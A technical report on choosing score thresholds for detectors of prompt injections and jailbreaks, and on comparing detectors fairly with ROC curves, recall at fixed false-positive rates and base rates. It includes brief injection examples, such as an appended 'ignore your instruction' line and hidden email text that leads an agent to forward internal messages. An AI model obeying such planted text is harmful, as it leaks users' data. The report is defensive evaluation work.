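# Choosing thresholds for classifiers that detect adversarial prompts, and comparing the classifiers fairly

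## How a score and a threshold produce errors

An adversarial prompt is text written to redirect a language model or make it drop its safety rules. Companies that build products on language models often screen incoming text for such prompts with a detector, which may be a trained classifier, a second language model or a probe on the first model's internal activations. The detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that the input is more likely to be an attack. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the product flags every input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Published results for two detectors can therefore differ because one ranks inputs better, or only because their thresholds were set differently.

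### The attacks and the detector's place

Most attacks belong to one of two families. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that compete with those the model is meant to follow. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising bot that receives the Declaration of Independence with an added final sentence telling it to ignore its instruction and print "Injected." The danger grows with agents, which are language models that can call tools such as email or a browser. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an email with hidden text asking the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, it reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. An injection that arrives in a document or a tool output is called indirect, but an injection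 can also appear in the user's own text.

A jailbreak instead tries to get the model to produce content that its safety training would make it refuse, and it need not subvert any application's instructions. In practice the labels overlap. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields filter sorts attacks by who wrote them. "User prompt attacks" include role-play personas, encoded requests and attempts to change the system's rules, while "document attacks" come from third parties.

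Every error rate depends on these boundaries. Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is malicious in some other way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) puts jailbreaks, injections, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system information in one malicious class. Flagging a jailbreak is therefore a false alarm under the first definition and a correct detection under the second. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines text in a tool output as an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what its user requested. "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop" is an instruction, but it addresses a human reader, so flagging it counts as an error.

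The simplest arrangement puts the detector in front of the model, where it forwards queries it classifies as benign unchanged and blocks the rest. An application developer can run it on that application's queries alone, or a model provider can run it on all traffic, including ordinary chat. With agents, the detector usually sits between the tools and the model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, assumes that a flagged tool output either is removed from the agent's context or halts the task until a human reviews it. Kale and Vishwanath study a set-up in which a flag only sends the output to a slower second check, such as another language model reading the conversation. A score that exists before the model begins its answer can be used to block the prompt, but a score that depends on the answer's own tokens can only support monitoring or a late intervention (*Are You Reading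 the Right Thing?*, 2026).

### What kind of number the score is

Fine-tuned text classifiers are the most common detectors. A developer takes a pre-trained language model, usually a small one, and trains it further on examples labelled as attack or benign. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The value for the attack class is the score. The fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison, including Meta's Prompt Guard, range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Some accept only 512 tokens at once, so for Prompt Guard Liu split long inputs into segments and used the highest segment score as the score for the whole input.

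A general-purpose language model can do the same job if someone prompts it to judge whether a text is an attack. The plainest version of such a judge returns a verdict, yes or no, and leaves no threshold to move. Changing its behaviour means rewriting its prompt, with results that are hard to foresee: across four wordings of a judge prompt, Fomin found that the share of indirect injections caught ran from 11%, with 1.4% of benign prompts flagged, to 93%, with 18.9% flagged. Liu gets a graded score out of a judge by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its first output token:

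score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48, the score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2. Calculating it requires access to the token probabilities, not just the model's answer.

Probes work on the activations that a model computes anyway while it reads. A linear probe takes the activations at some layer as a list of numbers h, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds a constant:

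s = w·h + b

A probe's score, s, can be any real number, and the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) can map it to the range from 0 to 1. Probes are attractive because they need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies a probe to all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier. Other scores from a model's internals need no trained classifier. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes a real-valued score from how the entropy of the model's predictions changes from layer to layer.

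The usual default threshold of 0.5 has no common meaning across detectors because their scores are on different scales. Applying an order-preserving function to every score and to the threshold doesn't change any decisions. For example, a probe with a threshold of 0 on its raw scores makes the same decisions as the same probe with a threshold of 0.5 after the logistic function.

Rounding can erase differences between raw scores when they are converted to probabilities. In double-precision arithmetic, raw scores of 40 and 50 both become exactly 1, and no threshold can then separate them. Kale and Vishwanath keep their scores as logits for this reason. Even when the probabilities remain distinct, the useful thresholds may all lie in a narrow range near 1. Jacob and colleagues tested Meta's original PromptGuard on their own benchmark and found that 2.91% of benign inputs scored above 0.5 and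 1.80% still scored above 0.999. Reducing that share to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), those three thresholds are 0, 6.9 and 9.0, which shows more clearly how far apart they are.

Some products do not show the score. Microsoft's Prompt Shields reports detection as true or false, and the customer chooses whether a detection blocks the request or only annotates it.

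### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once a threshold is in place, each input has one of four outcomes. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP) and a missed attack a false negative (FN). A flagged benign input is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a benign input that passes is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
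- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign inputs that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. Some papers report the false-negative rate, which is 1 − recall, instead of recall.

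Suppose a detector screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are benign. At the first threshold, it flags 80 of the attacks and 297 of the benign inputs. Recall is 80 / 100 = 80%, and the FPR is 297 / 9,900 = 3%. Precision is 80 / 377, or about 21%, so nearly four in five flagged inputs are benign, even though the detector passes 97% of benign inputs. Precision is low because benign inputs outnumber attacks by 99 to 1, so even a 3% FPR produces more false positives than there are attacks.

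Now raise the threshold in steps, with invented but plausible counts:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 297 | 80% | 3.0% | 21% | 0.34 | 96.8% |
| Higher | 60 | 99 | 60% | 1.0% | 38% | 0.46 | 98.6% |
| Higher still | 35 | 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.48 | 99.3% |
| Very high | 10 | 2 | 10% | 0.02% | 83% | 0.18 | 99.1% |

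Recall and FPR never increase as the threshold rises, because a stricter threshold never flags an input that a looser one let through. Precision usually rises, but it can fall if the highest-scoring inputs are benign, because raising the threshold then discards attacks first. Benign inputs can receive very high scores. Liu found that PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

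F1 rises and then drops, although the detector is the same in all four rows. This illustrates the objection in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold is set, not how well the detector separates attacks from benign text. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even worse here. A detector that flags nothing would score 99.0%, higher than the first two rows.

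How failures are counted can change these rates even when the detector stays the same. A judge sometimes refuses to answer or returns something unreadable, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) leaves such responses out of its classification measures except where it explicitly counts refusals as flags. If a judge flags 80 of 100 attacks and gives no usable answer on 5, recall is 80% when the failures count as misses and 84% when they are left out.

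The other is which attacks go into the denominator. Many injections fail because the model ignores them, and a defender may care mainly about the rest. *BASIS* (2026) defines "breach recall" as the share of successful attacks that the defence rejects, and from it the attack success rate that remains:

success rate with defence = success rate without defence × (1 − breach recall)

If 20% of attacks succeed against the bare model and the defence rejects 90% of those, 2% of all attacks still succeed. Kale and Vishwanath also report the share of otherwise successful attacks that a probe stops. This differs from recall, which counts every attack whether or not it would have succeeded against the bare model, so a comparison should list the two in separate columns.

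### Moving the threshold through its whole range

A detector's FPR and recall at one threshold form an operating point. Plotting the operating points for every possible threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. If the scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal. The rows of the table above are four points on one curve: (0.03, 0.80), (0.01, 0.60), (0.001, 0.35) and (0.0002, 0.10). A judge that returns only verdicts has only one operating point.

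The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a reading that involves no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign input, with ties counting half. For m attacks and n benign inputs,

AUROC = (pairs in which the attack scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign inputs score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first attack outranks all four benign inputs and the other two outrank three each. The attack therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 attack-benign pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Perfect separation would give 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

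Recall at a fixed FPR picks out one point on the curve. Choose a tolerable rate α, say 1%, and a named set of benign inputs. Then

t(α) = the lowest threshold at which FPR ≤ α

recall at α = the share of attacks that score above t(α)

With 9,900 benign inputs, a 1% false-alarm rate allows 99 false alarms. If no scores tie, the threshold goes at the hundredth-highest benign score, and recall in the example is 60%. Ties can make a target rate unreachable, because when many benign inputs share the top score, the detector must flag all of them or none. Jacob and colleagues record a recall of 0% for detectors that have no usable threshold at the target rate.

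*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking quality and quality at a threshold as complementary, and reports AUROC alongside recall at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR. The gap between them can be very large. Liu tested PIGuard and a judge built on the model Qwen2.5-7B on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks:

| Detector | Recall at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
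|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 73.1% | 20.0% | 0.83 | 2.1% |
| Qwen judge | 77.5% | 6.7% | 0.90 | 57.4% |

PIGuard and the judge have nearly the same recall at a threshold of 0.5, and the judge has a somewhat higher AUROC. Only the last column shows that PIGuard catches almost none of the adversarial prompts in this data when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

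Papers on detectors use "calibrate" for two unrelated operations. The first is picking a threshold so that the detector reaches a chosen FPR. *PVDetector* (2026) calibrates in this sense when it sets a threshold on 100 benign queries so that the FPR is at most 1%, which allows one false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses this sense when it describes classifiers "calibrated" to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges.

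In the older, statistical sense, scores are calibrated if they behave as probabilities, so that about 80% of inputs scored 0.8 are attacks. Neither kind of calibration implies the other. Squaring every score of a detector that is perfectly calibrated in this second sense turns 0.8 into 0.64, but about 80% of the inputs with that score are still attacks. The scores no longer work as probabilities, but the ROC curve is unchanged, and squaring the threshold as well reproduces every decision.

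Calibration in the statistical sense also depends on the mix of inputs. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on roughly equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. On such a mix, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the input is an attack. If the same detector is used on traffic in which 1% of inputs are attacks, with each kind of input otherwise unchanged, that input still scores 0.8, but the odds that it is an attack fall to 4 × 1/99, a probability of about 4%.

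To avoid this confusion, this report uses separate names for the two operations. *Setting a threshold* uses benign inputs kept apart from the test set. These inputs are the *threshold-setting data*, which many papers call the calibration set. *Score calibration* means adjusting scores until they behave as probabilities.

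## What one shared threshold does to a comparison

Many comparisons run every detector at a threshold of 0.5 and rank the detectors by F1 or accuracy. The ranking can then depend entirely on where 0.5 falls on each detector's scale, as a worked example with two invented detectors shows.

### Two detectors that differ by a constant

Detector A's log-odds scores are normally distributed for each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 on benign inputs and 1 on attacks. Detector B adds 1 to each of A's log-odds scores, so its means are −1 and 2. Adding a constant doesn't change how the inputs are ranked, so A and B have the same ROC curve.

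Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The gap between a random attack's log-odds and a random benign input's has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so for both detectors

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) = Φ(2.12) = 0.983

One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. A therefore needs a threshold at log-odds −2 + 2.33 = 0.33 to hold the FPR at 1%, and B needs one at 1.33. These thresholds are 0.58 and 0.79 on the scale from 0 to 1. A's recall is then Φ(1 − 0.33) = Φ(0.67), or 75%, and B's is the same.

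A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0. For A, that point lies two standard deviations above the benign mean and one below the attack mean. For B it lies one above the benign mean and two below the attack mean. The results look like those of two quite different products:

| At a threshold of 0.5 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Recall | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy, half the inputs attacks | 90.9% | 90.9% |
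| F1, half the inputs attacks | 0.903 | 0.915 |
| F1, 1% of inputs attacks | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Detectors A and B are equally good, since moving B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.73 makes it reproduce every decision that A makes at 0.5. When both use a threshold of 0.5, B has the higher F1 in the balanced test but a much lower F1 than A when attacks are rare. The order flips when attacks make up about 45% of the inputs. Their accuracy is the same in the balanced test because B's false positive rate equals A's false negative rate, and vice versa.

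Test sets for adversarial prompts can hold far more attacks than benign inputs, and F1 then favours whichever detector flags more. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 5,340 prompts, 79% of them attacks. An adapted version of StruQ, a defence built on a 7-billion-parameter model, had the highest F1, 0.880, but flagged 73% of the benign prompts. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.886, because its F1 is 2p / (1 + p) when a share p of the inputs are attacks. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, flagged only 6.8% of benign prompts and caught 57% of attacks. Its F1 was 0.717, but it had the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs that pass, so it does not depend on the proportion of attacks in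 the test set.

### Why 0.5 falls in different places

The constant that separates A from B could come from the training data alone. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss, learns the log-odds that hold in its training set. If it fits them well, its output for an input x is

log-odds(x) = ln [P(x | attack) / P(x | benign)] + ln (attacks in training / benign inputs in training)

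The first term compares how likely the text is among attacks and among benign inputs. The second term is the same for every input and depends only on the training mix. It is zero when the mix has equal numbers of each kind and about 1 when there are 2.7 attacks for every benign input, which would turn A into B. Weighting the loss has the same effect. If a developer counts an error on an attack w times as much as an error on a benign input, every log-odds rises by ln w. Real classifiers only approximate these log-odds, so the shift is never exactly the same for every input, and new training data also changes how well a detector ranks inputs.

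Hassan and colleagues fine-tuned nine copies of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, each on a different dataset of about 1,000 to 253,000 examples, and wanted to average their scores in a single system. All nine started from the same weights, but a score of 0.5 would not necessarily mean the same thing for each copy after training. So for each copy they found the threshold τ that maximised F1 on held-out data from its own dataset, and replaced its score p with p − τ + 0.5. If a copy's best threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and counts towards "benign". The best thresholds for products from different developers can be extremely far apart. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tuned two public detectors for F1 on the same data and got thresholds of 0.002 and 0.986.

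Overconfidence does not explain a classifier's bad results at a threshold of 0.5, because making scores more extreme does not move them across 0.5. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, examined nine language models trained to judge content as safe or unsafe. Several of them, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by a positive constant T. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5, and every other score stays on the same side of it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, applied temperature scaling to the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2. The average score of the attacks it missed rose from 0.01 to 0.29, but at 0.5 it still missed the same 39,119 of 41,981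 attacks.

At any shared threshold other than 0.5, a detector's confidence can affect which inputs it flags. Suppose one detector gives an input log-odds of 1.5, a score of 0.82, and a more confident detector triples every log-odds, giving the same input 4.5, a score of 0.99. Both flag the input at 0.5, but only the second flags it at 0.9. Raising the shared threshold to 0.9 to be strict with every detector therefore makes the comparison partly a measure of their confidence.

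The effect of a threshold also depends on how the detector produces its score. The judge in Lan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5, wrote its probability as text, so 0.5 there meant whatever the model rated as an even chance. The first Prompt Guard has three classes, and for tool outputs Liu followed Meta in adding the injection and jailbreak probabilities. An input with 0.35 for injection, 0.25 for jailbreak and 0.40 for benign then scores 0.60 and gets flagged, although "benign" is the most probable label. Taking the highest score over the segments of a long input also raises scores. If each benign segment has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the segments are independent, a benign ten-segment document has a nearly 10% chance of being flagged.

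### Fixing the number, the detector's threshold or the false-alarm rate

Three practices are easy to confuse because each of them holds something fixed. Applied to A and B, they give different thresholds:

| What stays fixed | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for all detectors | 0.5 | 0.5 | FPR, between detectors and between datasets |
| One threshold per detector, on every dataset | 0.58 | 0.79 | FPR, between datasets |
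| One FPR for all detectors, on every dataset | 0.58 on the first dataset, recomputed on the next | 0.79 on the first dataset, recomputed on the next | The thresholds |

Only the first of these is the kind of shared threshold that distorts comparisons between detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses the second practice. It sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of that detector's scores on ordinary benign prompts, then keeps it fixed to test whether the operating point holds when the data changes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses the third practice for its recall figures at fixed false-positive rates. It also picks thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign inputs. Applying this rule to every model family gives each its own threshold, but their false-positive rates can still differ.

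Switching from the first practice to the third can reverse a published ranking. Lan and colleagues compared their GPT-5.5 judge with Jev, a commercial model trained to return usable probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge caught 82.9% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of benign inputs, while Jev caught 35.1% and flagged 4.8%. At a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), Jev caught 12.5% of attacks and the judge 8.4%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so this is weak evidence that Jev is better at strict thresholds, where neither detector would be much use. But the judge's 48-point lead at 0.5 was plainly due in good part to its higher FPR. Detectors of AI-generated images show the same pattern. In *REALIS* (2026), FPR at 0.5 ranged from under 1% to 59%, and on the hardest test images the ranking by F1 correlated at only 0.35 with the ranking by area under the ROC curve.

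### Fifteen detectors on the text that agents read

Liu's October 2026 re-evaluation of fifteen released detectors and two judges reports both the false alarms at the default threshold and the recall at a matched false positive rate.

Labelled tool outputs are scarce, so Liu generated them. AgentDojo includes the tool calls that solve each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. The simulated environment contained no attacks, so all 339 outputs were benign. To get injected outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's attack texts at every point where the benchmark allows one and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the first run, and as benign if it was unchanged. Repeating this for three attack texts gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs.

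An earlier attempt to label the outputs searched them for the attack text. AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, which breaks long passages across lines, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attacks and labelled it benign. Correct detections of those attacks would have counted as false alarms.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and its tools return JSON. Replaying its 675 tasks produced 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and took the attacks' wording from another benchmark, InjecAgent. This produced 584 injected outputs. BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers, supplied 1,200 benign and 2,435 injected texts.

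The table gives the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 on clean tool outputs, then recall at the threshold that produces 1% FPR on each benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | FPR at 0.5, AgentDojo | FPR at 0.5, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
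| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen judge | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
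| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers' false-positive rates range from zero to 93.1%. Comparing recall at that threshold would set JasperLS, which flags most inputs, against Horizon-Labs, which flags almost nothing benign. The first two columns show that JasperLS is unusable as installed, but when its threshold is raised to give a 1% false-positive rate, it catches 23.4% of AgentDojo's attacks, about eleven times as many as PIGuard.

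PIGuard and the Qwen judge have almost the same recall at a shared threshold of 0.5, which hides a 55-point difference in recall at 1% FPR. The bootstrap intervals at 1% FPR do not overlap (0.0–4.4% for PIGuard and 52.5–62.7% for the Qwen judge). A constant offset like B's cannot explain this difference, because it would not change recall at 1% FPR. PIGuard's recall is low there because it scores some harmless tool outputs as high as nearly any attack.

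Liu also removed the YAML field names, so that PIGuard saw only the values. At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, the same as the judge's, and its recall rose from 73.1% to 74.3%. The two detectors look almost interchangeable at that threshold, but at 1% FPR, PIGuard's recall was still only 3.0%. A comparison at one false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to a much stricter one, and a fair comparison matches detectors at the rate at which they are meant to run.

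#### How far the rankings carry over

Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of detectors. It is the share of detector pairs that the two tests order alike minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. For recall at 1% FPR, Liu found a correlation of 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two agent benchmarks. None is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, a moderate real correlation could easily go unnoticed.

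Detectors' FPRs at a threshold of 0.5 had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.001) between AgentDojo and τ-bench, so about five in six pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both benchmarks. How readily a detector flags benign tool outputs at 0.5 is therefore a fairly stable trait, but it can't be predicted from the detector's behaviour on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the two sets of tool outputs.

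Liu attributes the unstable recall rankings to training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. Liu tested on the other half, whose attacks are not in PIGuard's training set but came from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document. The overlap matters because people have relied on BIPIA to evaluate PIGuard. According to Liu, a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, published by the developers' university, WashU, reported that PIGuard had ranked first.

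Training on an attack's wording was not enough by itself for a detector to catch it. PIGuard's training set also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks it had not. Horizon-Labs' detector, which scored highest on both agent benchmarks, had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no text from the three benchmarks in the sources searched. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles that of their training inputs.

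The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the fifteen detectors have enough published training data to audit, the search finds only exact copies, and the comparison of seen and unseen attacks includes only nine unseen ones. Prismor also does well on AgentDojo, although its developers fine-tuned it on injections written as prompts, not on attacks planted in tool outputs. Liu's explanation is that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, as direct injections do, which makes the wording of the attack matter after all.

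#### How firm the figures at 1% are

Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same benign inputs as the test, and notes that this favours the detectors. A company has to set its threshold in advance, and may then see a different false-alarm rate. The thresholds also differ between benchmarks, so a row of the table does not show how a detector with one fixed threshold would perform on all three.

The AgentDojo test is also smaller than its counts suggest. Its benign outputs are those the planted attack left unchanged, so the same outputs recur with each attack text, and the 585 benign outputs are 195 outputs repeated three times. A 1% allowance therefore lets a detector flag only one or two distinct tool outputs, and a single harmless text with a high score can move the threshold a long way. This fits the Llama judge's wide interval, from 26.6% to 75.2%, which Liu traces to a few high-scoring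 benign outputs. The intervals for the other detectors are probably somewhat too narrow, since resampling treats the copies as separate evidence.

Those 195 outputs also exclude the ones in which an attacker could have written something. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the 195 and 29.5% of the full clean set, which implies that it flagged about 42% of the other 144 clean outputs. The test therefore compares attacks in one kind of output with harmless examples of another. The 55-point gap between PIGuard and the Qwen judge can hold up despite these doubts, but a gap of five or ten points between neighbouring classifiers in the table may not.

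### What a default threshold can tell a reader

Testing detectors at their default thresholds makes more sense than the example of A and B suggests, because many people never change the threshold. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a Mozilla.ai tool that lets developers swap one detector for another by changing a name in the code, and its sample program reads only a valid-or-not result. For a developer who uses the tool this way, only the error rates at the default matter. Shire and Kim give this reason for running public detectors at 0.5. By Liu's count, PIGuard at its default threshold would flag a harmless output in 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, which a table listing only recall at 1% FPR would omit.

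A default threshold also requires no data from the user. Setting a threshold for 1% FPR takes many inputs from the right source, and someone has to confirm that they are benign. A team that has not launched its product has no such traffic yet.

The strongest argument for comparing classifiers at a default threshold of 0.5 may be that nobody can fit a default to the test set. Liu's recall figures at 1% FPR benefit from thresholds chosen on the test data, while the FPRs at 0.5 do not. Researchers who compare their own detector with other people's can favor it more easily when they choose a threshold for each. But a fixed threshold prevents only one kind of tuning. Sheltron accepts a label that states where a text came from, and when Liu changed that label from "other" to "tool_result", Sheltron's FPR at 0.5 on τ-bench dropped from 85.6% to 4.4%. Researchers can similarly tune a judge by changing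 the wording of its prompt. Also, 0.5 is not always the default. If a developer recommends another threshold, a test at 0.5 measures a configuration that few people would use.

Results at a threshold of 0.5 describe how well the default boundary transfers to a new workload, as Lan and colleagues say of their own results. They don't show which detector separates attacks from benign prompts better, or which one a team should choose if it plans to set its own threshold. Shire and Kim compare F1, recall and FPR only among detectors whose thresholds they set in the same way, because otherwise the differences may come from where the thresholds fell.

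When a paper reports both recall and false positive rate (FPR) at a shared threshold, the results sometimes show that one detector is better over a range of FPRs. On AgentDojo at a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge had higher recall than PIGuard (77.5% against 73.1%) and a lower FPR (6.7% against 20.0%). Lowering a threshold never lowers recall, so on this data the judge must catch more attacks than PIGuard at every FPR from 6.7% to 20%. The results don't show which detector catches more at an FPR of 1%. When one detector has both higher recall and a higher FPR, as GPT-5.5 had against Jev and B had against A, the results don't show which is better at any FPR, because the two may be points on the same ROC curve.

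## Deciding how many false alarms are acceptable

A team can decide how many false alarms to accept before looking at any detectors, because the decision depends on the team's traffic and the consequences of errors. Suppose a company's email agent handles 20,000 tasks a day and reads five tool outputs per task, for a total of 100,000 outputs. The company guesses that 100 of them carry an injection. Its security staff can review 200 flagged outputs a day. If a detector caught all 100 injections, the staff would have time for 100 false alarms among the 99,900 benign outputs, which is an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 1%, a common choice in research papers, they would face 999 false alarms a day.

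### Precision when attacks are rare

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With recall at 80%, precision is:

| Base rate | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |

Better recall does little for the bottom row. The odds that a flagged input is an attack equal π/(1 − π) × R/F, so raising recall from 80% to 100% multiplies them by only 1.25, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% multiplies them by ten. A team that wants a precision of at least P can solve for the FPR:

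F ≤ R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

If the email company wants half its flags to be real attacks and expects a recall of 80%, it needs an FPR of 0.08% or less. With perfect recall, the limit would rise to 0.1%.

Test sets rarely resemble the bottom row. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of a hijack in the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors, a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and an analyst receives 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions. By the same arithmetic, the precision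 of the better of Shire and Kim's two fine-tuned detectors falls from 89% to 7% as injections go from one input in ten to one in 1,000.

The kind of benign traffic matters about as much as the base rate. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard-benign ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard-benign. A budget of "1% FPR" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which benign inputs it applies to.

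The base rate is usually a guess, and it has to count the same kind of event as recall. Abbasi and colleagues count successful hijacks, which are rarer than attempted injections. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on the related problem of defending against deepfakes, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also points out that a defender can raise the effective base rate by checking only high-value decisions. For example, if attacks elsewhere can do little harm, the email company could screen only the outputs its agent reads during tasks that send mail or move money.

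### Putting a price on each error

Precision shows how many flags will be wrong, but whether that is too many depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that an input is an attack, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

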